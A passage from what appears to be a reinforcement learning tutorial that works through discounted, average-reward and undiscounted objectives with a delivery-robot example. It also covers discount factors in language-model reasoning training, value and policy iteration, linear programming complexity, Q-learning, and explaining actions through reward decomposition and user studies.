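Take the delivery robot with the policy "recharge when low". On each charged step it has a 0.5 chance of becoming low, and a low step always leads back to charged. So d(low) = 0.5 d(charged), which means that the robot is charged two thirds of the time and low one third of the time. Its average reward is

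g = (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × (−1) = 7/3, or about 2.33 per step.

A robot that never recharges earns an expected total reward of 16 before it strands itself, and nothing afterwards. Its average reward per step therefore approaches 0 as the number of steps grows.

Average reward and discounted value are closely connected. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* presents an expansion that goes back to Blackwell:

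V(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The term h(s), called the bias, is the total advantage or disadvantage of starting in state s, compared with earning g at every step from the beginning. For the robot that recharges when low, it is 1.11 in the charged state and −2.22 in the low state. At γ = 0.9, the first two terms give 24.44 and 21.11, close to the exact values of 24.48 and 21.03.

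The expansion also helps explain why learning gets harder as γ rises. At γ = 0.99 the two values are 234.4 and 231.1, so the robot has to learn a difference of only about 3. Most of each value is the shared term g/(1−γ), which doesn't affect the choice of action. The method in *Reward Centering* (2024) removes this term by subtracting the average of the observed rewards from every reward. This substantially improved discounted methods on continuing problems, and the improvement grew as γ approached 1.

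Temporary rewards don't affect the average reward, however large they are. Suppose the robot recharges on 99% of the occasions when its battery is low and works on the other 1%. It will eventually strand itself, so its average reward is 0, the same as that of a robot that never recharges. Yet starting from a full battery, it earns an expected total of about 1,402, compared with 16 for the robot that never recharges. The bias can break the tie, because it equals this expected total when g = 0. Arthur Veinott generalised this idea in 1969 with a series of criteria that compare average reward first, then bias, then further terms, and end in Blackwell optimality.

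Average reward can also be harder to compute or learn. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, note that it lacks the contraction that discounting provides. Model-free algorithms typically need the MDP to be "communicating" instead, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The delivery robot's MDP is not communicating, because nothing leads out of "stranded". A robot that starts there has an average reward of 0 under every policy.

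Adding a rescue would make the MDP communicating, but it could also change the best policy. Suppose a crew returned a stranded robot to full charge in one step, with a penalty of c. A robot that never recharged would then average two charged steps, two low steps and one rescue per cycle. Its average reward would be (16 − c)/5, which is more than 7/3 whenever c is less than about 4.33. If a designer added a rescue with no penalty just to satisfy an algorithm's requirements, the robot's best policy would be to let its battery run flat.

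Kazemi and colleagues found average-reward learning more effective than competing discounted methods on continuing tasks with rules about long-run behaviour. Their tasks were communicating, meaning that the agent could get from any state to any other, so the results don't cover a robot that can get permanently stuck. Chen and colleagues report substantial recent progress on efficient average-reward algorithms, but say that many basic statistical questions remain open.

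### Goals that a discounting planner never reaches

Discounting can also stop an agent from finishing a task that is supposed to end. Suppose a robot can circle for ever with a penalty of 1 per step, or go to its goal with a single penalty of 12. Without discounting, the total penalty for circling is infinite. At γ = 0.9 it is only 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so the optimal policy is to circle for ever. Waiting one step adds a penalty of 1 but lowers the discounted penalty for reaching the goal from 12 to 10.8, a reduction of 1.2. The robot faces the same choice at the next step, so it never goes. At γ = 0.95, waiting lowers the goal penalty by only 0.6 and the total penalty for circling is 20, so the robot goes straight to the goal. The optimal policy switches at γ = 11/12, or about 0.917.

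In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for deterministic planning problems with positive costs. If a problem has both a route to the goal and a loop that avoids it, then for some choice of costs and discount factor, the optimal discounted plan never reaches the goal.

Their example has states 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A step from state x costs x + 1, so walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the walk has a discounted cost of 11.43 and the wall costs 10, so the robot stays at the wall. A robot that starts in state 2, 3 or 4 still goes to the goal, because it has fewer expensive steps ahead. Testing the planner only from those states would miss the failure. For a robot that starts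 at 0, the best plan switches from the wall to the goal when the discount factor rises above about 0.916.

Discounting gives less weight to whatever comes later, so it made agents hurry toward success in the previous section and makes them put off costs here. Georgiev and colleagues recommend avoiding both distortions by using real costs, such as time or energy, and ending the task at the goal, which keeps the total cost finite without a discount factor.

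Average cost is not a safe substitute. If the task ends at the goal and costs nothing afterwards, every route to the goal has an average cost of 0, however expensive it is. The designer could instead send the robot back to state 0 each time it reaches the goal, but walking there costs more per step than pushing against the wall, so the robot needs a bonus for reaching the goal. If the return takes one step, the bonus must be more than 9, so that (15 − bonus)/6 is below 1. But if there is also a shortcut that costs 20 and takes three steps, including the return, a bonus above 25 makes the robot take this more expensive route because it can collect the bonus more often.

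### Why language models usually train without discounting

Yang and colleagues found that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1. A response has a maximum length, so the return is finite without discounting. The reward usually arrives only at the end, and with γ = 1 a correct answer is worth the same however many tokens it took. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 would be worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.007 after 5,000. Lambert adds that γ = 1 helps the algorithm treat all the tokens in a response as parts of one action.

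Too much discounting can discourage useful reasoning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that lowering the discount factor on the reward for correctness made a model switch approaches more often and give up on any that did not soon lead to an answer. Performance fell when the factor was too low. However, a low factor worked well for a penalty on repeated text because it concentrated the penalty on the tokens near the repetition. The researchers therefore gave each reward its own discount factor.

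But training without a discount doesn't reward brevity. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes reasoning models that write long answers even to "what is 2+3", and suggests that reasoning applications may need discounting. It proposes training with several discount rates and pairing each with an instruction, ranging from "Work as quickly as possible" to one that allows as much time as needed.

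A fixed penalty per token is an alternative to discounting, but *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem in 500 tokens. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, trying is worth 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so giving up immediately is better. With discounting, trying is worth 0.1 × γ^500, which is small but always positive. However, a discounted model may get almost no credit for a correct answer that takes much longer than the effective horizon.

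### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on mathematics problems. They trained four models with GRPO, with and without a discount. If a response contained K reasoning tokens, its reward was

γ^K × (1 if the answer was correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting.

The discount applied only to reasoning tokens and only to the reward for correctness. When the discount covered the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%, and the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. Training also penalised each model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

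For each model, they looked for the strongest discount that did not lower accuracy on the training problems. The table gives first-attempt accuracy and average response length.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
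| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 37% shorter in these rows, while accuracy mostly changed by less than one percentage point. On another test, called MINERVA, Phi-4's responses became 43% shorter and its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 29.9%. The larger gain on AIME is weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning, because AIME has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to fewer than two of them. The evidence that discounting shortens responses is much stronger, since they became shorter with every model on every test. But even without discounting, the average response was under 1,300 tokens, so it is unclear how well the method would work for reasoning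 many times longer.

The theory behind the method explains why the discount has to be mild. For γ close to 1, a policy that succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it succeeds has a discounted value of roughly

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)].

As γ approaches 1, differences in accuracy, p, increasingly outweigh differences in length, L. Ayoub and colleagues proved that a Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies that share it, the shortest correct answers. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the policies being compared. If one policy is right 90% of the time in 400 tokens and another is right 88% of the time in 200, the more accurate one has the higher expected discounted return only when γ is above about 0.9999. In a further experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower values of γ reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy.

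### Which objective fits which task

| Task | Suitable objective | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The owner is impatient, or the task has a constant risk of ending | Discounted return, with γ set by that preference or risk | If policies are approximate, specify where the agent starts |
| The task ends at a goal and every step has a cost | Undiscounted total cost | The agent can reach the goal, and no loop is free |
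| The task never ends and the agent can recover from any mistake | Average reward | Losses during the early steps don't matter |
| The task never ends, but the early steps matter or some mistakes are permanent | Average reward with bias as a tie-breaker, or discounted return from a fixed start | Whether the best policy changes as γ rises |
| A language model writes one response and receives a reward at the end | Undiscounted reward, γ = 1 | Whether responses grow longer without becoming more accurate |
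| The same, but long responses are expensive | γ slightly below 1, applied to reasoning tokens | Accuracy compared with undiscounted training |

It isn't always obvious whether a task ends. Each of the delivery robot's trips ends, but the charge left in its battery carries over to the next trip, so the designer should treat the whole series of trips as one continuing task. If the designer instead maximised the undiscounted total reward of each trip separately, the robot would have no reason to save charge for the next customer.

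## Computing values and an optimal policy

Once the designer has settled the states, rewards and discount factor, finding the best policy is a matter of calculation. The Bellman equation used so far gives the value of a policy that somebody has already chosen. The Bellman optimality equation replaces that policy's action with the best available one:

V*(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s, a, s') V*(s')].

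Here max_a means the largest value over the actions available in s. The same equation for Q-values is

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s, a, s') max_{a'} Q*(s', a'),

and the two are linked by V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a). For the delivery robot with a low battery and γ = 0.9, the first equation becomes

V*(low) = max(4 + 0.45 V*(low), −1 + 0.9 V*(charged)).

For a fixed policy the equations are linear, so Gaussian elimination solves them. The optimality equations are non-linear because they include a maximum, and it isn't obvious that they have a solution.

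### Why there is exactly one solution

The right-hand side of the optimality equation defines an update, B, that takes any set of value estimates V and returns a new set, BV. If two sets of estimates, U and V, differ by at most d in every state, then BU and BV differ by at most γd in every state. For a given state and action, the reward is the same under U and V, and the discounted averages of the next values differ by at most γd, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them. B then takes the largest total over the actions, and if every number in a list changes by at most γd, the largest number also changes by at most γd.

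The equation has at most one solution. If two solutions differed by d, the update would leave both unchanged but also bring them within γd of each other, which is possible only if d = 0. A solution exists because repeating the update from any starting point makes each change at most γ times the one before. The estimates therefore converge to a limit, and this limit satisfies the equation.

Now let π* be the policy that picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Then V* satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for π*, which also has only one solution, so V* is the value of π*. To see that no other policy does better, take any policy at all, including one that randomises or remembers the past. The optimality equation says that V*(s) is at least as large as the expected reward from any action plus γ times the expected V* afterwards. Applying this N times gives

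V*(s_0) ≥ E[r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^{N−1} r_{N−1}] + γ^N E[V*(s_N)].

The last term goes to zero as N grows, which leaves the expected return of the other policy on the right. So π* is optimal from every state, even though it is deterministic and depends only on the present state. If two actions tie for the maximum, there are several optimal policies with the same values.

### Value iteration

The proof is also an algorithm. Value iteration starts from any estimates, usually zero, and applies the update to every state again and again. Each pass through the states is a sweep. For the robot at γ = 0.9, the stranded state stays at 0 and the other estimates change as follows:

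| Sweep | V(charged) | Work when low | Recharge when low | V(low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 7.60 | 5.80 | 2.60 | 5.80 |
| 3 | 10.03 | 6.61 | 5.84 | 6.61 |
| 4 | 11.49 | 6.97 | 8.03 | 8.03 |
| 5 | 12.78 | 7.61 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 17 | 21.18 | 11.81 | 17.73 | 17.73 |
| 73 | 24.47 | 13.46 | 21.03 | 21.03 |

On the fourth sweep, for example, recharging is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10.03 = 8.03, using the charged value from the third sweep, while working is worth 4 + 0.45 × 6.61 = 6.97. This is the first sweep on which recharging is better. Because the estimates start at zero, their values after k sweeps are the best expected returns over k steps. The table therefore also shows that a robot with a low battery should work if it has three steps left and recharge if it has four.

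An owner who stopped as soon as the best action had stayed the same for three sweeps would have got the wrong policy. A safer rule looks at the size of the last change. Suppose the last sweep changed no value by more than δ. The next sweep would change none by more than γδ, the one after by no more than γ²δ, and so on, so the estimates are within

γδ + γ²δ + γ³δ + … = γδ/(1−γ)

of the true values. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the owner should stop when the largest change is at most ε(1−γ)/γ. For an error of 0.01 at γ = 0.9, that means a change of about 0.0011, which happens on sweep 73. The true error is then 0.009.

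The right policy appeared 69 sweeps earlier, and the owner can be sure of it without waiting for all 69. After sweep 17 the last change was 0.367, so every estimate is within 3.30 of the true value. With these estimates, recharging is worth 18.06 and working 11.98. Each figure could be wrong by up to 0.9 × 3.30 = 2.97. Recharging must still be better, because it is worth at least 15.09 and working is worth at most 14.95.

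This works because the robot's two options are far apart in value. In another model they could differ by a millionth, and the owner wouldn't know that beforehand. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) point out in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that no known target accuracy always suffices to obtain an optimal policy, which is why solving a model exactly is a different problem from solving it approximately.

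Value iteration also slows down as γ approaches 1. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, so reducing the error a thousandfold can take up to 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999.

### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration works with complete policies. Each round has two steps:

1. Evaluation: solve the linear Bellman equations for the current policy exactly.
2. Improvement: in every state, switch to the action with the highest Q-value under those values, keeping the current action if it ties for the highest.

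The algorithm stops when no action changes. Suppose the initial policy is that the robot always works. Evaluation gives V(charged) = 13.22 and V(low) = 7.27. Recharging on a low battery is worth −1 + 0.9 × 13.22 = 10.90, which is more than 7.27, so the policy switches to recharging in that state. The second evaluation gives V(charged) = 24.48 and V(low) = 21.03. Working on a low battery is now worth 13.47, which is less than 21.03, so no action changes and the algorithm stops.

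The value of a low battery rose to 21.03, although the improvement step had given only 10.90. The smaller number is the value of recharging once and then returning to the old policy. If recharging once is an improvement, recharging twice is at least as good, because the second recharge improves on the old policy in the same way. Repeating this argument indefinitely gives the value of the new policy. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (Qiao and Yao, 2026) gives a short proof for a single switch in two-player games, of which an MDP is the one-player case. The value of the changed state rises by at least the increase calculated in the improvement step, and no other state's value falls.

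Each round therefore either produces a strictly better policy or ends the algorithm. The algorithm can't return to an earlier policy, and a finite model has finitely many policies, so it eventually stops. When it does, the current values satisfy the optimality equation, so the policy is optimal and the algorithm needs no stopping tolerance.

A round of policy iteration also gets at least as close to the optimal values as one sweep of value iteration from the same starting values. The sweep gives the value of taking the best actions once and then following the old policy, while the round gives the value of taking them for ever. Each round therefore multiplies the gap to the optimal values by at most γ, and often by much less.

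A round of policy iteration takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration. In a model with 1,000 states and ten actions in each, a sweep takes about 10 million multiplications. Evaluating a policy exactly means solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which takes about 330 million by ordinary elimination. A common compromise, modified policy iteration, replaces the exact evaluation with a few sweeps in which the policy stays fixed.

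### Linear programming and Dantzig's rule

A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Alan Manne showed in 1960 that such a program can represent an MDP, according to Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The trick is to replace each maximum with one inequality per action. For a discounted MDP, the program is to minimise the sum of all the V(s) subject to

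V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s, a, s') V(s') for every state s and action a.

For the robot, this means minimising V(charged) + V(low) + V(stranded) subject to four conditions:

- V(charged) ≥ 4 + 0.45 V(charged) + 0.45 V(low)
- V(low) ≥ 4 + 0.45 V(low) + 0.45 V(stranded)
- V(low) ≥ −1 + 0.9 V(charged)
- V(stranded) ≥ 0.9 V(stranded)

The values 30, 26 and 0 meet all four conditions, with a sum of 56. The optimal values 24.48, 21.03 and 0 also meet them, with a sum of 45.52, and no values with a smaller sum do. This is because updating a V that meets the conditions can't raise any of its values. Repeated updates converge to V*, so V must be at least as large as V* in every state.

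At the solution, the third condition holds with equality, which means its action is optimal. The second has a slack of 7.57, which is the value lost by working once on a low battery.

George Dantzig's simplex method solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner along the edges of the region that the inequalities define. In the dual, a companion form of the MDP's linear program, each corner is a deterministic policy and each edge joins two policies that differ in one state. Dantzig's rule finds the state and action with the largest advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), changes the policy only in that state, and evaluates the new policy before choosing again. If the largest advantages in three states were 1, 3 and 2, Howard's method would switch the action in all three states at once, while Dantzig's rule would switch it only in the state with an advantage of 3. The two methods do the same thing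 in the delivery robot example because the robot has only one decision to make.

### How the cost grows with the size of the model

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states, the number of actions and the number of digits in the rewards, probabilities and discount factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm meets a stricter standard, under which the limit on arithmetic operations can't depend on the number of digits and the intermediate numbers can't grow too long.

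Linear programming can solve discounted MDPs in polynomial time for any discount factor, as has been known for decades. For a fixed discount factor, Yinyu Ye found a strongly polynomial algorithm in 2005, and in 2011 he proved that policy iteration and the simplex method with Dantzig's pivoting rule are also strongly polynomial.

The result for policy iteration follows from a short argument, close to the one researchers later used to sharpen his bound. Let D be the largest gap between the optimal values and those of the starting policy. The starting policy loses value at each step by choosing worse actions, and these losses add up to at most the largest single loss times 1/(1−γ). So at least one of its actions must lose (1−γ)D or more each time the agent takes it, and any policy that uses this action has a gap of at least (1−γ)D. After k rounds the gap is at most γ^k D, so once γ^k is below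 1−γ, no later policy can use the action.

At γ = 0.9, every 22 rounds eliminate another action unless the policy is already optimal, so the total number of rounds is at most 22 times the number of actions that can be eliminated. This bound does not depend on the rewards or transition probabilities. For the robot, which has one action to eliminate, the bound is 22 rounds, but the algorithm needed only one switch.

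Graur and colleagues turned elimination into a general method. It takes a policy, solves the model approximately, and uses the result to prove that one of the policy's actions is not optimal, much as 17 sweeps ruled out working on a low battery. It then deletes that action and repeats. In the worst case, each approximate solution eliminates only one action. If the method picks the policy at random, it eliminates more actions on average, and the expected number of repetitions falls from roughly the number of actions to roughly the number of states.

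The table gives upper bounds on the arithmetic needed for an exact solution, as Graur and colleagues list them. S is the number of states, A is the total number of actions over all states, and h is the effective horizon. ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, which is below 2.372.

| Method | Bound, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Ye's 2005 interior-point method | A⁴ log(Sh) |
| Howard's policy iteration | (S^ω A + S A²) h log h |
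| Elimination with value iteration | S^ω A + S A² h log h |
| Random elimination with a fast linear-programming method | (S² A + S^3.5) log h, times powers of log A |

Howard's bound is proportional to h log h, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it about fifteenfold. The bounds that depend on h only through its logarithm increase much less.

For years nobody knew whether that dependence was real in deterministic MDPs, where each action always leads to the same next state. The known examples in which Howard's method was exponentially slow all relied on random transitions. Zhong and Ye (2026) settled the question in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* by building deterministic models with at most two actions per state on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states.

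Their models make policy iteration count in binary. The actions chosen in certain states represent the digits of a number. The rewards are set so that changing the lowest 0 to a 1 gains more than is lost by resetting the digits below it. Adding one therefore always improves the policy, and the algorithm passes through every number in turn. By their formula, a 20-digit counter needs 2,369 states, and policy iteration goes through about a million policies before it finishes.

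The discount factor in these models is 1 − 1/(4^N r_max), where N is the number of states and r_max is the largest reward before a final shift. For the 20-digit counter, the effective horizon is more than 10^1,400 steps. The horizon had to be exponentially long, because the bound for a fixed γ rules out exponential behaviour otherwise. A designer can learn little from this result about models with γ = 0.99, but it does show that the discount factor cannot be removed from Howard's bound.

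Dantzig's rule avoids this problem on deterministic MDPs, where Ian Post and Ye proved in 2015 that it is strongly polynomial whatever the discount factor. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to coordination, since Howard's method chooses an improvement for each state as if the actions in the other states were fixed. But changing one state's action at a time can also take exponentially many steps. Qiao and Yao cite examples of this for Dantzig's rule in MDPs with random transitions and no discount, and they constructed more in deterministic discounted games with two players.

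### The general case

That left open whether any algorithm is strongly polynomial for all discounted MDPs when γ is part of the input. A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would be enough, but the mathematician Stephen Smale listed finding one among his problems for the 21st century. In *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (October 20, 2026), Dadush, Koh and colleagues still described it as an outstanding open question.

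Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI solved this problem five weeks later, on November 24, by releasing a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Any finite discounted MDP can be written as a linear program with one unknown per state and one inequality for each action available in each state, so the algorithm works for all of them, however close γ is to 1.

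OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerned how many edges separate the corners of such regions. In some linear programs, the shortest route between two corners has more edges than any polynomial bound allows. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial-time simplex method that visits only exact corners. She considers the practical relevance limited, partly because real implementations don't visit only exact corners.

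Discounted MDPs never have this problem. Any deterministic policy can be turned into any other by changing one state's action at a time, so reaching the best policy never requires more switches than there are states. Howard's method and Dantzig's rule are slow on some examples because they go through a longer sequence of policies than necessary.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

All of these methods take the table of probabilities as exact. A robust MDP instead gives a range for each probability and looks for the policy with the best value in the worst case. Suppose every 0.5 in the robot's table could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst case for a robot that recharges when low is that a working step drains a full battery with probability 0.6, which gives

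V(charged) = 4 + 0.9 [0.4 V(charged) + 0.6 V(low)], with V(low) = −1 + 0.9 V(charged).

The solution has a value of 22.47 when the robot is charged and 19.22 when its battery is low. Working once on a low battery and then recharging as usual would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 19.22 = 10.92 in the worst case, which is less than 19.22, so the robot should still recharge.

The improvement step is harder in a robust MDP because each action has infinitely many possible sets of probabilities. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy iteration is still strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor when each probability may vary by a given amount around its estimate. The uncertainty must be separate for each pair of state and action, so that the worst case for one pair doesn't limit the worst case for another.

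Zhong and Ye's paper on robust MDPs covered uncertainty described by any linear inequalities. For a fixed γ, they showed how to build a single linear program of polynomial size whose solution gives the robust values and policies. They noted that a strongly polynomial algorithm for this whole class would also solve the general linear-programming problem. OpenAI has now solved the general problem, so Zhong and Ye's construction gives strongly polynomial algorithms for the whole class.

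None of these results reduces the size of the model. The 20 yes/no features from earlier still produce 1,048,576 states, and a bound that grows with the fourth power of the number of actions is useless at that size.

### Learning the values without a table

Q-learning estimates Q* from experience, without knowing the transitions or rewards. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s', it updates one number:

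Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)].

Each update moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a'), where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. The target is a single sample of the right-hand side of the optimality equation.

Suppose the robot's estimates are Q(low, recharge) = 10 and Q(charged, work) = 20, and α is 0.1. It recharges, receives a reward of −1 and returns to the charged state. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (17 − 10) = 10.7.

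Unlike recharging, working on a low battery can have different outcomes. Suppose the robot has already learned every Q-value correctly, including 13.47 for working when low. If it works and gets stranded, the target is 4. If it works and stays low, the target is 4 + 0.9 × 21.03 = 22.93. With α = 0.1, the first outcome lowers the estimate by 0.95 and the second raises it by 0.95. These changes cancel on average, but a constant step size keeps the estimate fluctuating around the correct value. The standard proof of convergence therefore requires α to shrink, though not so fast that learning stops early, and the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

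The delivery robot can't meet the second requirement by itself, because once stranded it never returns to the low-battery state. Somebody has to put it back in service or supply a fleet of robots. The robot doesn't have to follow the policy it is learning about, because the target uses the best estimated action in the next state, whatever the robot does there. A robot that sometimes works on a low battery as an experiment can therefore still learn the values of the optimal policy.

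Taking a maximum over noisy estimates biases the result upward. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.5. Q-learning can pass this overestimate on to earlier states until more data correct it.

When there are too many states for a table, Q-learning has to use function approximation. Fitting a neural network to the targets can increase errors by more than the factor γ reduces them, so the contraction proof no longer guarantees convergence, and the agent has to act on values that may be wrong.

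### The loss from acting on inaccurate values

Suppose every estimated value is within ε of V*, and the agent picks the action that looks best according to the estimates. Its policy can fall short of the optimum by at most

2γε/(1−γ)

in any state. To see why, compare the action the agent picks with the best one. Each Q-value calculated from the estimates is wrong by at most γε. The agent's action can therefore look as good as the best one only if it is really worse by no more than 2γε. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step, and discounting the losses gives 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …). If the errors are in the Q-values themselves, as they are after Q-learning, each mistake loses at most 2ε and the total is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

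The first bound is 18ε at γ = 0.9, 198ε at 0.99 and 1,998ε at 0.999. No smaller general bound is possible. For example, suppose a robot at a junction can park for ever with a reward of 0, or drive round a loop back to the junction with a reward of −1.8 each time. At γ = 0.9, both states have a true value of 0, because parking is optimal. If the estimates are 1 for the junction and −1 for the parked state, then ε = 1, and looping appears to be worth −1.8 + 0.9 = −0.9 and parking 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. If the robot breaks the tie by looping, it faces the same tie on its return and loops for ever. It then loses 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18, which equals the bound.

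The bound is often much larger than the actual loss, because it assumes that the errors make the wrong action look better and that the agent can repeat its mistake for ever. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires values accurate to about 0.005. But at that discount factor, the delivery robot's Q-value on a low battery is 231.10 for recharging and 118.40 for working once, so every value could be wrong by as much as 56 and the robot would still recharge.

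## Explaining an action from the agent's values

The owner of the delivery robot sees it return to its charger while customers are waiting, and asks why. The direct answer is that, on a low battery, recharging has a Q-value of 21.03 and working has a Q-value of 13.47. This is correct but doesn't help her much. The numbers have no unit she would recognise, and the designer could change both without changing what the robot does, for instance by adding the same constant to every reward. She also can't learn the reason from them, since a robot that recharged because it earned a bonus at the charger could have the same two values.

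*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. The owner is asking about a single action, which most of the methods below explain by splitting its Q-value into parts.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

Reward decomposition starts with the designer naming the types of reward that the agent can receive. If R_c(s, a) is the reward of type c, the total reward R(s, a) is the sum of R_c(s, a) over all types. Each type has its own Q-value, Q_c(s, a), which is the expected return when only rewards of that type count. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

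Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

The delivery robot has two types of reward: 4 for each working step and −1 for each recharge. Each type has its own Bellman equations. For charging, under the policy "recharge when low", they are

K(charged) = 0.9 [0.5 K(charged) + 0.5 K(low)]

K(low) = −1 + 0.9 K(charged),

which give K(charged) = −3.10 and K(low) = −3.79. If the robot works once on a low battery, it has a 0.5 chance of still being low on the next step, so the charging part is 0.9 × 0.5 × (−3.79) = −1.71. The delivery parts follow in the same way. Some totals below differ by 0.01 from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

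| Action on a low battery | Deliveries | Charging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 24.83 | −3.79 | 21.03 |
| Work once, then recharge whenever low | 15.17 | −1.71 | 13.47 |
| Difference | 9.66 | −2.09 | 7.57 |

Recharging gains 9.66 in deliveries and loses 2.09 in charging. The owner can now see that the robot goes to its charger for the sake of later deliveries.

The parts add up to the Q-value only if they all assume the same policy. Suppose the designer instead calculated each part for the policy that is best for that part alone. The best policy for the charging part would never recharge after this one time, so the charging part would be −1 instead of −3.79. The total would then be 23.83, which no policy can achieve.

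A learning agent can estimate the parts of each action's value separately and choose the action whose parts have the highest sum. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the parts then belong to the agent's own decision process. An explanation fitted to the agent after training may not match that process.

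The decomposition includes only what the designer has rewarded. The robot's table has no separate reward for stranding, so stranding shows up only as a smaller number for deliveries. The owner learns that working now means fewer deliveries later, but not that this is because the robot may run out of battery on a pavement.

### User studies of reward decomposition

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the method on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one quarter of the map at each of 14 decision points. The agent's Q-values each had six parts, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

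At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. One group also saw bars for the parts of each action's Q-value. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the values. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

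The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone significantly improved scores. But when Anderson and colleagues pooled the two groups that saw reward bars and compared them with the two that didn't, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence (p = 0.086).

The explanations helped people describe the agent, but there is little sign that they helped people predict its actions. Prediction accuracy varied greatly from one decision point to the next and did not improve during the session. At three decision points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. One control participant got the right answer at one of these points by assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with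 both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

Septon and colleagues set participants the narrower task of working out an agent's priorities. They recruited participants online and analysed results from 127 people for a simulated motorway and 159 for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The motorway had four agents, trained with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent put first, or that it had no preference. Some saw reward bars beside still images of the agent's situation, while others saw short videos without bars.

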